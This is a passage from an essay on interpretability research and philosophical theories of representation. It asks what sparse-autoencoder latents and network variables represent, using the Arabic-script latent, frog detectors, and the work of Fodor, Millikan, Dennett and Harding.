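Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. They think the network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense, because someone could use the map to control the network as if it were running the algorithm. But they deny that every such claim is a good explanation. Researchers usually want to know what a system will do with inputs they haven't tested. If a child has solved the task with shapes and faces by comparing the two relations, the child should also solve it with arrows that point up or down. This prediction holds only if the child processes the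 arrows in the same way as the faces. That is likely if the variables have vehicles "native to how the system works", and unlikely if they exist only under a contrived map. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle new versions of a task.

They also mention that Sutter's group found the required maps very hard to learn. This is difficult to reconcile with the group's reported score of 100 per cent, so the difficulty of finding a contrived map doesn't seem to be a reliable safeguard.

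Prediction on new inputs seems the right goal, but researchers also need to decide which maps to allow before they see the results. As with the Othello probes, the map should be too simple to do the task by itself, and it should do much better than the same kind of map on an untrained network. For example, no weighted sum of two inputs that are each 0 or 1 is enough to determine whether they are equal. If a weighted sum of a layer's activations is enough, the network has already done the necessary nonlinear step, and the comparison with an untrained network shows whether training was responsible. The map should also be accurate on kinds of input that were not used to fit it. Its complexity could be informative too, since Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed.

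The features of the modular-addition network easily qualify as units of its computation. Each cosine and sine is a weighted sum of neuron activations, and the network's output weights compute the same sums, so the researchers didn't have to invent the map from activations to features.

Even with suitable maps, more than one algorithm may fit. Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence identifies an explanation only up to an equivalence class, a set of explanations that the available tests can't tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. The clock and pizza algorithms also look the same to anyone who checks only for correct answers and circles. A researcher can tell them apart by measuring how the scores depend on the distance between the inputs.

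### A variable that counts

A program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions. A counter value of 4 doesn't describe anything in the program's input or output, but the program couldn't stop at the right time without the counter. A neural network could presumably contain such a variable too, unless a single pass through its layers is too short for anything like a loop. A model writing a list might also keep track of being on the third item, but that is a property of the text as well.

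Researchers who label latents by the text that activates them would probably miss a loop counter. The passages that activated it might have nothing in common except that the network had reached the same stage of its computation. If the network always reached that stage in the same layer, the counter would have the same value there for every input. An SAE could then include the counter in its fixed bias and have no latent for it.

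The counter is a feature under the computational definition because changing it would have a predictable effect. If someone reset it from 7 to 4, the network should repeat the step three more times. But we could predict this only after working out that there was a loop, so studying latents one at a time wouldn't be enough to identify the counter.

The neurons of the pizza networks are a real example of something similar. It makes sense to describe each neuron as supplying one rectangle in the approximation of an area, which requires knowing what the other neurons do. One could also describe it as a property of the input, since its activation depends on the input numbers, but this makes less sense because the description would be an arbitrary-looking list of the sums to which the neuron responds.

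### Latents in causal graphs

Researchers have tried to find units of computation in language models by building causal graphs whose nodes are latents. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced one kind, sparse feature circuits, in 2024, and Anthropic's circuit tracing takes a similar approach. For the words "The keys to the cabinet", such a graph might connect a latent for plural subjects to the higher probability the model assigns to "are" than to "is". Researchers can test the connection by switching the latent off and checking whether the difference in probability shrinks.

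This brings latents closer to meeting the computational definition, because the graph excludes latents that fire reliably but affect nothing. But as with the refusal direction, another set of parts might have the same effect on the model's behaviour.

The test also can't correct a poor choice of nodes. In the coloured-shapes example, an SAE might have nine latents although the network processes colour and shape separately. Switching off the latent for red circles would still change what the network does with red circles, so the latent would pass the test and stay in the graph, even though the network's algorithm has no variable for red circles.

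Some researchers therefore complain that methods fitted to activations recover the structure of the data instead of the mechanism. Heap's group, for example, found latents with good labels even in networks with random weights. Yip and colleagues make the related point, for modular addition, that someone can know the features entering and leaving a layer without knowing how the layer computes one from the other. An SAE trained on the number representations of a clock network and a pizza network would find circles in both, but the circles would not show which algorithm each network applies to them.

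Parameter decomposition addresses the complaint by describing the weights. The modular addition research suggests that activation-based methods can also work if researchers treat their findings as hypotheses. Nanda and colleagues began with patterns in the network's representations of numbers, then examined the weights that act on those patterns and removed the patterns one at a time. Stopping after the first step would have given them six frequencies instead of five.

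## Arabic text: what philosophical theories of content say a feature represents

Experiments can show that a network uses an internal state without settling what the state represents. One of the best-studied latents, which fires on Arabic text, is an example. Bricken and colleagues found it in 2023 by training an SAE with 4,096 latents on a one-layer language model. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent fired, and nearly all its strongest activations were on Arabic script. No single neuron responded in the same way. The latent raised the probability of tokens in Arabic script, and when the researchers fixed it at a high value, the model wrote Arabic text. A second model, trained from a different random seed, had a very similar latent.

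Few latents have better evidence behind them, but the evidence fits at least three accounts of what this one represents:

- the current characters are in Arabic script;
- the text is in the Arabic language;
- the next token will be in Arabic script.

In ordinary Arabic text, all three are true at once. But people write Persian and Urdu in versions of the Arabic script, and they sometimes type Arabic in Latin letters, so the script and the language don't always occur together. At the end of an Arabic quotation in an English article, the current character is in Arabic script but the next one isn't. Bricken and colleagues called the latent "Arabic script", which fits the first account best.

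The latent might misrepresent the other 19 per cent of the tokens on which it fired, those tokens might be part of what it represents, or the SAE might have isolated the direction imperfectly.

### Flies, food and small dark moving things

Philosophers have long debated the same problem using the frog. The convexity detectors that Lettvin and colleagues recorded fire when a fly passes. A fly is also food for a frog and a small dark moving thing, so the cell could represent any of these. The choice determines what counts as a mistake. A frog will snap at a lead pellet flicked past it, and the cell's response to the pellet is a misrepresentation if the cell represents flies or food, but accurate if it represents small dark moving things.

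The philosopher Jerry Fodor called a general form of this difficulty the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains it with a brain state that dogs normally cause but that a horse also causes in poor light. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", so it is never wrong.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an internet forum, applies the problem to neural networks. A direction might represent horses but sometimes activate for a cow at night. A researcher who looked only at its activations would call it polysemantic, although it has one meaning and is sometimes wrong. The same doubt could arise about the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and car fronts. Researchers need an account of what makes a response an error before they can say that this neuron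 has two meanings rather than one meaning and many errors.

### Information and its causes

According to informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that these theories explain why probes are relevant to representation, since a successful probe shows that activation vectors carry information about a property. But in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense of the word, a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. Representations can be false, so representation requires more than this kind of information.

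Correlation also doesn't settle what a feature represents. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one. The cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a piece of texture. If carrying information is enough for representation, the cell represents all three. The Arabic latent likewise carries information about the script, the language and the next token. Choosing the property with the strongest correlation wouldn't help, because a disjunction such as "Arabic script or one of the other things on which this latent fires" can always fit perfectly.

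Dretske tried to make room for error by proposing that a state gets its content from what it carries information about during a learning period, so later uses of the state can be wrong. Fodor objected that even if no horse appeared during that period, a horse in poor light would have caused the "dog" state then too. For a language model, the obvious learning period is training. Arabic training text contains the script, the language and the next token together, so this proposal doesn't determine which of them the feature represents either.

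Fodor's own solution is that a state represents the cause on which its other causes depend. Horses in poor light cause the "dog" state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, horses would stop too, but dogs would still cause it if horses stopped. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence.

This does rule out some contents for the Arabic latent. A future token can't cause the latent to fire now, so the latent can't represent the next token. The Arabic language probably affects the latent only through its characters. If the latent stopped responding to the characters, it would stop responding to the language. But a model that had learned the script only from Persian might still respond to the characters. Researchers could test this by training small models on text without Arabic-language passages.

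However, the same reasoning seems to imply that the latent represents tokens rather than the script. The model receives text as tokens, and many Arabic characters are split into two of them. The latent's response to characters depends on its response to these tokens. Landau and Keren raise a similar worry about a brain state that is supposed to represent dogs, since reflected light and the image on the retina also cause it. Fodor's theory can therefore exclude the language and the next token as what the latent represents, but it may also exclude the script, which is the answer Bricken and colleagues gave.

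### What the state is for

According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. They explain error as a failure to perform that function. A state keeps its function even when it fails, just as a stopped heart is still supposed to pump blood because hearts evolved to do that.

According to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a state represents whatever has to be true for its consumers, the systems that use it, to succeed in the way that explains why they evolved. Snapping at things helped a frog's ancestors only when those things were nutritious, so the cell represents food. Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. The frog's visual system evolved to respond to things that are small, dark and moving, and it cannot respond to nutrition as such, so on her view the cell represents something small, dark and moving.

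A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore misrepresented it according to Millikan but not according to Neander. Fodor doubted that evolution could decide such cases. Natural selection depends on how many flies a frog eats, and in the frog's pond that number is the same whether we describe its target as flies, food or small dark things.

The two theories disagree about the Arabic latent in the same way. In a one-layer model, the latent's only consumer is the set of weights that turns the layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. Raising the probability of Arabic script reduces the loss only if the next token is in Arabic script, so on a consumer-based theory, the latent represents that the next token is in Arabic script. The weights that produce the activations can respond only to the current token and earlier ones, so a producer-based theory says the latent represents Arabic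 characters that have already appeared.

Further experiments could help establish whether the latent represents a script or a language under each theory. Persian has letters that Arabic lacks, including one for the sound "p". If the latent raises the probability of those letters too, its consumers use it to predict a script. If it mainly favours letter sequences typical of Arabic, they may use it to predict the language. To apply the producer-based theory, researchers would have to find out which texts shaped the weights during training, and whether these included Persian and Urdu. But no experiment on the network could show which of the two theories is correct.

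The effect of clamping the latent raises the question of whether it describes the text as Arabic or works more like an instruction to write Arabic. Millikan thinks many simple representations do both, like a hen's call that signals food to her chicks and also brings them over. Williams and colleagues point out that believing a house is on fire is different from intending to set it on fire, and that researchers have hardly investigated whether a similar distinction exists in networks.

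Any function that training on text created must belong to the direction in the network rather than to the SAE latent, because that training shaped the network's weights, and the SAE was trained later with a different objective. The latent indicates that function only as accurately as it indicates the direction.

### Training and Swampman

Teleosemantics applies to language models only if training can give their states functions. In natural selection, organisms vary and some leave more descendants than others. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how each weight affects the loss and adjusts all the weights, without a population of varying networks.

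The philosopher Nicholas Shea has a broader theory, which *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies to language models. On this theory, a system's tasks depend on what stabilised its behaviour, which can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the behaviour's contribution to keeping the system in existence. Training seems to qualify as learning from feedback. The one-layer model continues Arabic text with more Arabic because doing so reduced the loss.

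What counts as success for a model depends on the feedback it received in training. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but most people haven't heard. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because that remains the most likely continuation. If people had also trained the model to give correct answers, by rating its responses, the same answer would be a failure. Bricken's model was trained only to predict tokens, which favours contents related to prediction.

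Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment tests whether history should matter to content. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person. The copy behaves like the original, but it has never learned or evolved, so classical teleosemantics implies that its internal states represent nothing. Landau and Keren report Shea's reply that Swampman has no settled contents at first but acquires them as it interacts with the world and learns from the results.

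If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of Bricken's model, the new network would have the same Arabic latent, and every probe and intervention would give the same result. On a strict historical theory, though, the latent would represent nothing. Shea's reply may not help here, because most language models don't adjust their weights while people use them. The network could perhaps acquire contents if people kept it running because it predicted text well, since its behaviour would then contribute to its survival.

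This is awkward for researchers who hope to read contents from weights and activations, because if history fixes content, even a complete description of the network isn't enough without its training record. The objection isn't decisive, since such records exist for real models. A commenter on the forum dialogue rejects the appeal to purpose for a different reason. People can mistake a comet for a star although neither has mattered to their evolution. The commenter thinks mistaking a cow for a horse consists in making wrong predictions, such as expecting to see a horse when the light comes on. On this view, the Arabic latent misrepresents a token if it leads the model to predict Arabic script that doesn't follow. This account suits a model whose whole task is prediction, but it might be harder to apply to a latent deep inside a larger network, where many other states also affect the prediction.

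Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that the main theories of mind, including teleosemantics, can't explain how a physical system first comes to represent anything, because at some step they assume that it already does. Wu holds that the system's own organisation must be able to treat a genuine representation as wrong, and that an observer's judgement isn't enough. Training compares the model's predictions with the actual next token, but the comparison takes place in the training program and stops when training ends, so it is unclear whether it counts as part of the system's own organisation.

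### Matching relations

A map represents a region partly because the distances between its dots match the distances between towns. Structural theories of content extend this idea to internal states. A single latent has no internal relations to compare, so one would have to consider the Arabic latent's position among others. Suppose a model also had latents for Persian and Hebrew text. Persian shares a script with Arabic but belongs to a different language family, whereas Hebrew is related to Arabic but has a different alphabet. The geometry would match the relations between scripts if the Arabic direction were closer to the Persian one, and the relations between languages if it were closer to the Hebrew one.

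But such matches can easily arise by chance. Williams gives the example of a frog whose neural activity happens to mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Landau and Keren describe a similar problem in research on whether large models come to share one representation of reality. Gröger and colleagues proved that chance correlations become more numerous as models grow. When they corrected for this, many of the similarities others had reported between models disappeared.

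So structural correspondence isn't enough for representation in any system, including language models. Most structural theorists add that the system must exploit the correspondence, and Williams divides this requirement into two conditions. First, later processing must be sensitive to the relations between the internal states. If neurons differed slightly in colour, those differences might match something in the world, but nothing in the brain would respond to them. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the internal relations match relations in the world.

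There is some evidence of sensitivity. Merullo and colleagues found that language models answered questions about capital cities partly by adding a particular vector. When this vector was added to an activation vector that would have produced the answer "China", the model produced "Beijing" instead. The same vector worked for other countries, but it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

Success is harder to test, because a model that has seen only text might match either the world or the statistics of text. Chen and colleagues found directions in two language models that corresponded to latitude and longitude. Moving a city's vector away from its correct coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country. Williams argues that because the models had learned only to predict text, the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were, not whether they were true. Williams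 adds that they didn't check whether disturbing the match with word statistics would have done more damage.

Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model represents real capitals or only word statistics. Australia's capital is Canberra, but "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney". Researchers could adjust a layer's geometry to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which adjustment helped the model more. A model might use real capitals even to predict text, for instance by starting from the right answer and then imitating someone who knows little geography. Williams therefore concludes that text-only models could represent the world, but that nobody has yet shown which of its structures they represent.

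The corresponding experiment for Arabic would move the Arabic direction towards either the Persian or the Hebrew direction. If the model's predictions depended on the geometry, the experiment could distinguish whether the direction represents script or language. It might not distinguish the current script from the script of the next token, since the relations between scripts are the same in both cases.

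### Contents as tools of explanation

Daniel Dennett thought it was a mistake to look for a deeper fact behind such choices. One of his examples is a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. In the United States, its "accept" state meant that a quarter had arrived, and accepting the Panamanian coin would have been an error. In Panama, the owner has chosen the machine to detect the local coin, so the same state means that the local coin has arrived, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

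According to Dennett, we ascribe contents to a system because it helps us predict and explain what the system does. He thinks that where two ascriptions work equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct. If a Persian publisher used Bricken's model to recognise text in its own files, we could say that the latent now detected Persian.

Frances Egan's view is similar in one respect. As Wu describes it, she thinks contents are posited by a theorist and aren't properties that states have in themselves. On this view, someone who studies the frog's eye can say that the cell represents small dark moving things, and someone who studies how frogs survive can say that it represents food. Likewise, researchers who want to know how the model recognises its input can describe the Arabic latent in terms of characters, while those who want to control its output can describe it in terms of the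 next token.

This explains why all three descriptions seemed reasonable at first. But if the latent responds equally to Arabic and Persian, "the Arabic language" will lead to wrong predictions whatever the researcher's purpose is. Applying an interpretive view therefore requires knowing how the latent behaves in unusual cases as well as what the explanation is for. Interpretive views can rule out descriptions that fail, but by design they leave open the choice among those that succeed.

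### Harding's three criteria

Researchers can make some progress without choosing a theory. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, collects conditions that philosophers with different theories widely accept, and turns them into experiments. She considers a system that performs a task, such as judging whether sentences are grammatical, with some measure of how good its outputs are. A pattern of activation vectors represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria:

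- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for one of the vectors to misrepresent the property.

Her example of misrepresentation is a language model that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". The model may have rejected it because it treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation works only if some internal state represents parts of speech and misrepresented "waltzes".

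Probes test for information and then stand in for the later layers. For the use criterion, Harding defines an intervention, "ablate", that removes what a successful probe reads while leaving the rest of the vector as unchanged as possible. If the system was using the information, it should then do worse at the task. A single probe might read the information in a way that the later layers don't, so the definition refers to all successful probes, which experimenters can only approximate. Two more interventions test for misrepresentation. "Modify" makes a vector indicate the wrong property, which should usually harm performance, and "correct" repairs a vector that was already wrong, which should usually improve it.

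Harding's conditions on interventions rule out some popular methods, including iterative null-space projection, which removes a property from activation vectors. Researchers train a linear probe for the property, remove each vector's component along the probe's weights, and repeat this with new probes until none can detect the property. According to Williams and colleagues, Harding concludes that the method can't distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from other content that happens to accompany it.

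A simplified version of the Arabic case shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer has one coordinate for the script and another for the language, so that Arabic text gives (1, 1) and English text gives (0, 0). A probe trained on these texts to detect the Arabic language will probably give both coordinates equal weight. Removing the component along (1, 1) turns the Arabic vector into (0, 0), and the model stops predicting Arabic letters. The same thing would happen if the later weights used only the script coordinate, so a researcher who concluded that the model was using the language could be wrong.

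Adding Persian text, which gives (1, 0), would make the probe rely on the second coordinate. Removing that coordinate would then turn the Arabic vector into (1, 0) and leave the script intact. But this works only because the researcher already suspected that script and language might be confused.

The third criterion is the most controversial. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it for a general account, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. The paper also objects to tying representation to a task, although it accepts this for Harding's practical aims. Williams would keep the link to a task but use training to identify the task, whereas Harding stipulates the task.

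Whether a network can misrepresent also depends on how closely an algorithm has to match it. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that implements a simple algorithm except in one case, where it gives a wrong answer. A more complicated algorithm that includes the exception would match the network perfectly, so the exception would no longer count as an error. For the Arabic latent, the competing variables are "Arabic script" and "Arabic script, plus these odd tokens". The odd tokens count as mistakes only if we prefer the first variable, which is less accurate. We might prefer it because it is simpler, or because the rest of the system tends to correct the effects of the odd tokens. I think the second reason gives a better test than asking whether a mistake is possible in principle, because someone can check whether later layers make such corrections.

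### Knowledge that no state carries

All these theories assign contents to states, but we may be able to attribute a belief to a system even if none of its states represents it. In the 1970s, Dennett described a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was useful for predicting the program's moves, but the program contained no such rule. The habit emerged from many other instructions.

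Dennett later called this kind of knowledge tacit. He argued that systems need it because explicit rules can't be enough. If a system looked up a rule before every step, it would need another rule for how to apply the first, and so on without end. At some point, it must simply be built so that it does the right thing. For example, a pocket calculator adds correctly without containing a statement of the laws of arithmetic.

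The chess-playing network described earlier might move knights correctly without representing the rule for how they move, in which case its knowledge of the rule would be tacit. A probe that failed to find the rule would show only that the network had no representation of it that the probe could read, so the network could still know the rule. Similarly, a system could consistently pursue a goal that no latent represents, so an inventory of latents can't by itself establish that a model lacks that goal.

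### Which definitions need a theory of content

Several definitions of "feature" avoid these problems because they describe only the vehicle. Researchers can find a direction, a sparse latent or an entry in the shortest description without saying what it is about. The same is mostly true of units of computation. Researchers can use an interchange intervention to show that two neurons act as one variable, and they need a view about content only when they name that variable "the first pair matches". Geiger and colleagues derive that content from the variable's causal role, but they assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents. The 2019 definition of robust and non-robust features doesn't need a theory of content either, because it doesn't mention networks.

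A definition needs such a theory if it makes something a feature because of what it represents. The clearest case is the definition based on concepts that people can name, since someone has to decide whether a latent represents the script or the language. The definition based on larger networks has the same problem whenever researchers ask which property a neuron is dedicated to. So does the claim that Othello-GPT represents "mine" rather than "black", but here the network combines the squares in ways that fit only one of the two descriptions, so theories that consider how the network uses a representation should agree.

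The oldest definition, that a feature is whatever a unit responds to, amounts to a simple informational theory and has the same weakness. No response can be a mistake, because anything the unit responds to counts as part of the feature. Cammarata's group gave more weight to strong responses, which makes it easier to dismiss weak ones as noise but doesn't explain how a strong response could be an error.

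Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true decomposition, and they think feature splitting looks like a failure only if we assume that it does. On this view, one latent for Arabic script and several for different kinds of Arabic text could both be good descriptions, as long as each description helps someone explain, predict or change what the network does.

This is persuasive about levels of detail, but less so about disagreements between SAEs that differ only in their random seed. Those SAEs have the same size and purpose, so a difference in purpose can't justify both sets of latents. Pluralism about parts also doesn't settle what each part represents. If a larger SAE divided the Arabic latent in three, researchers would still have to ask whether each new latent represented characters, a language or the next token.
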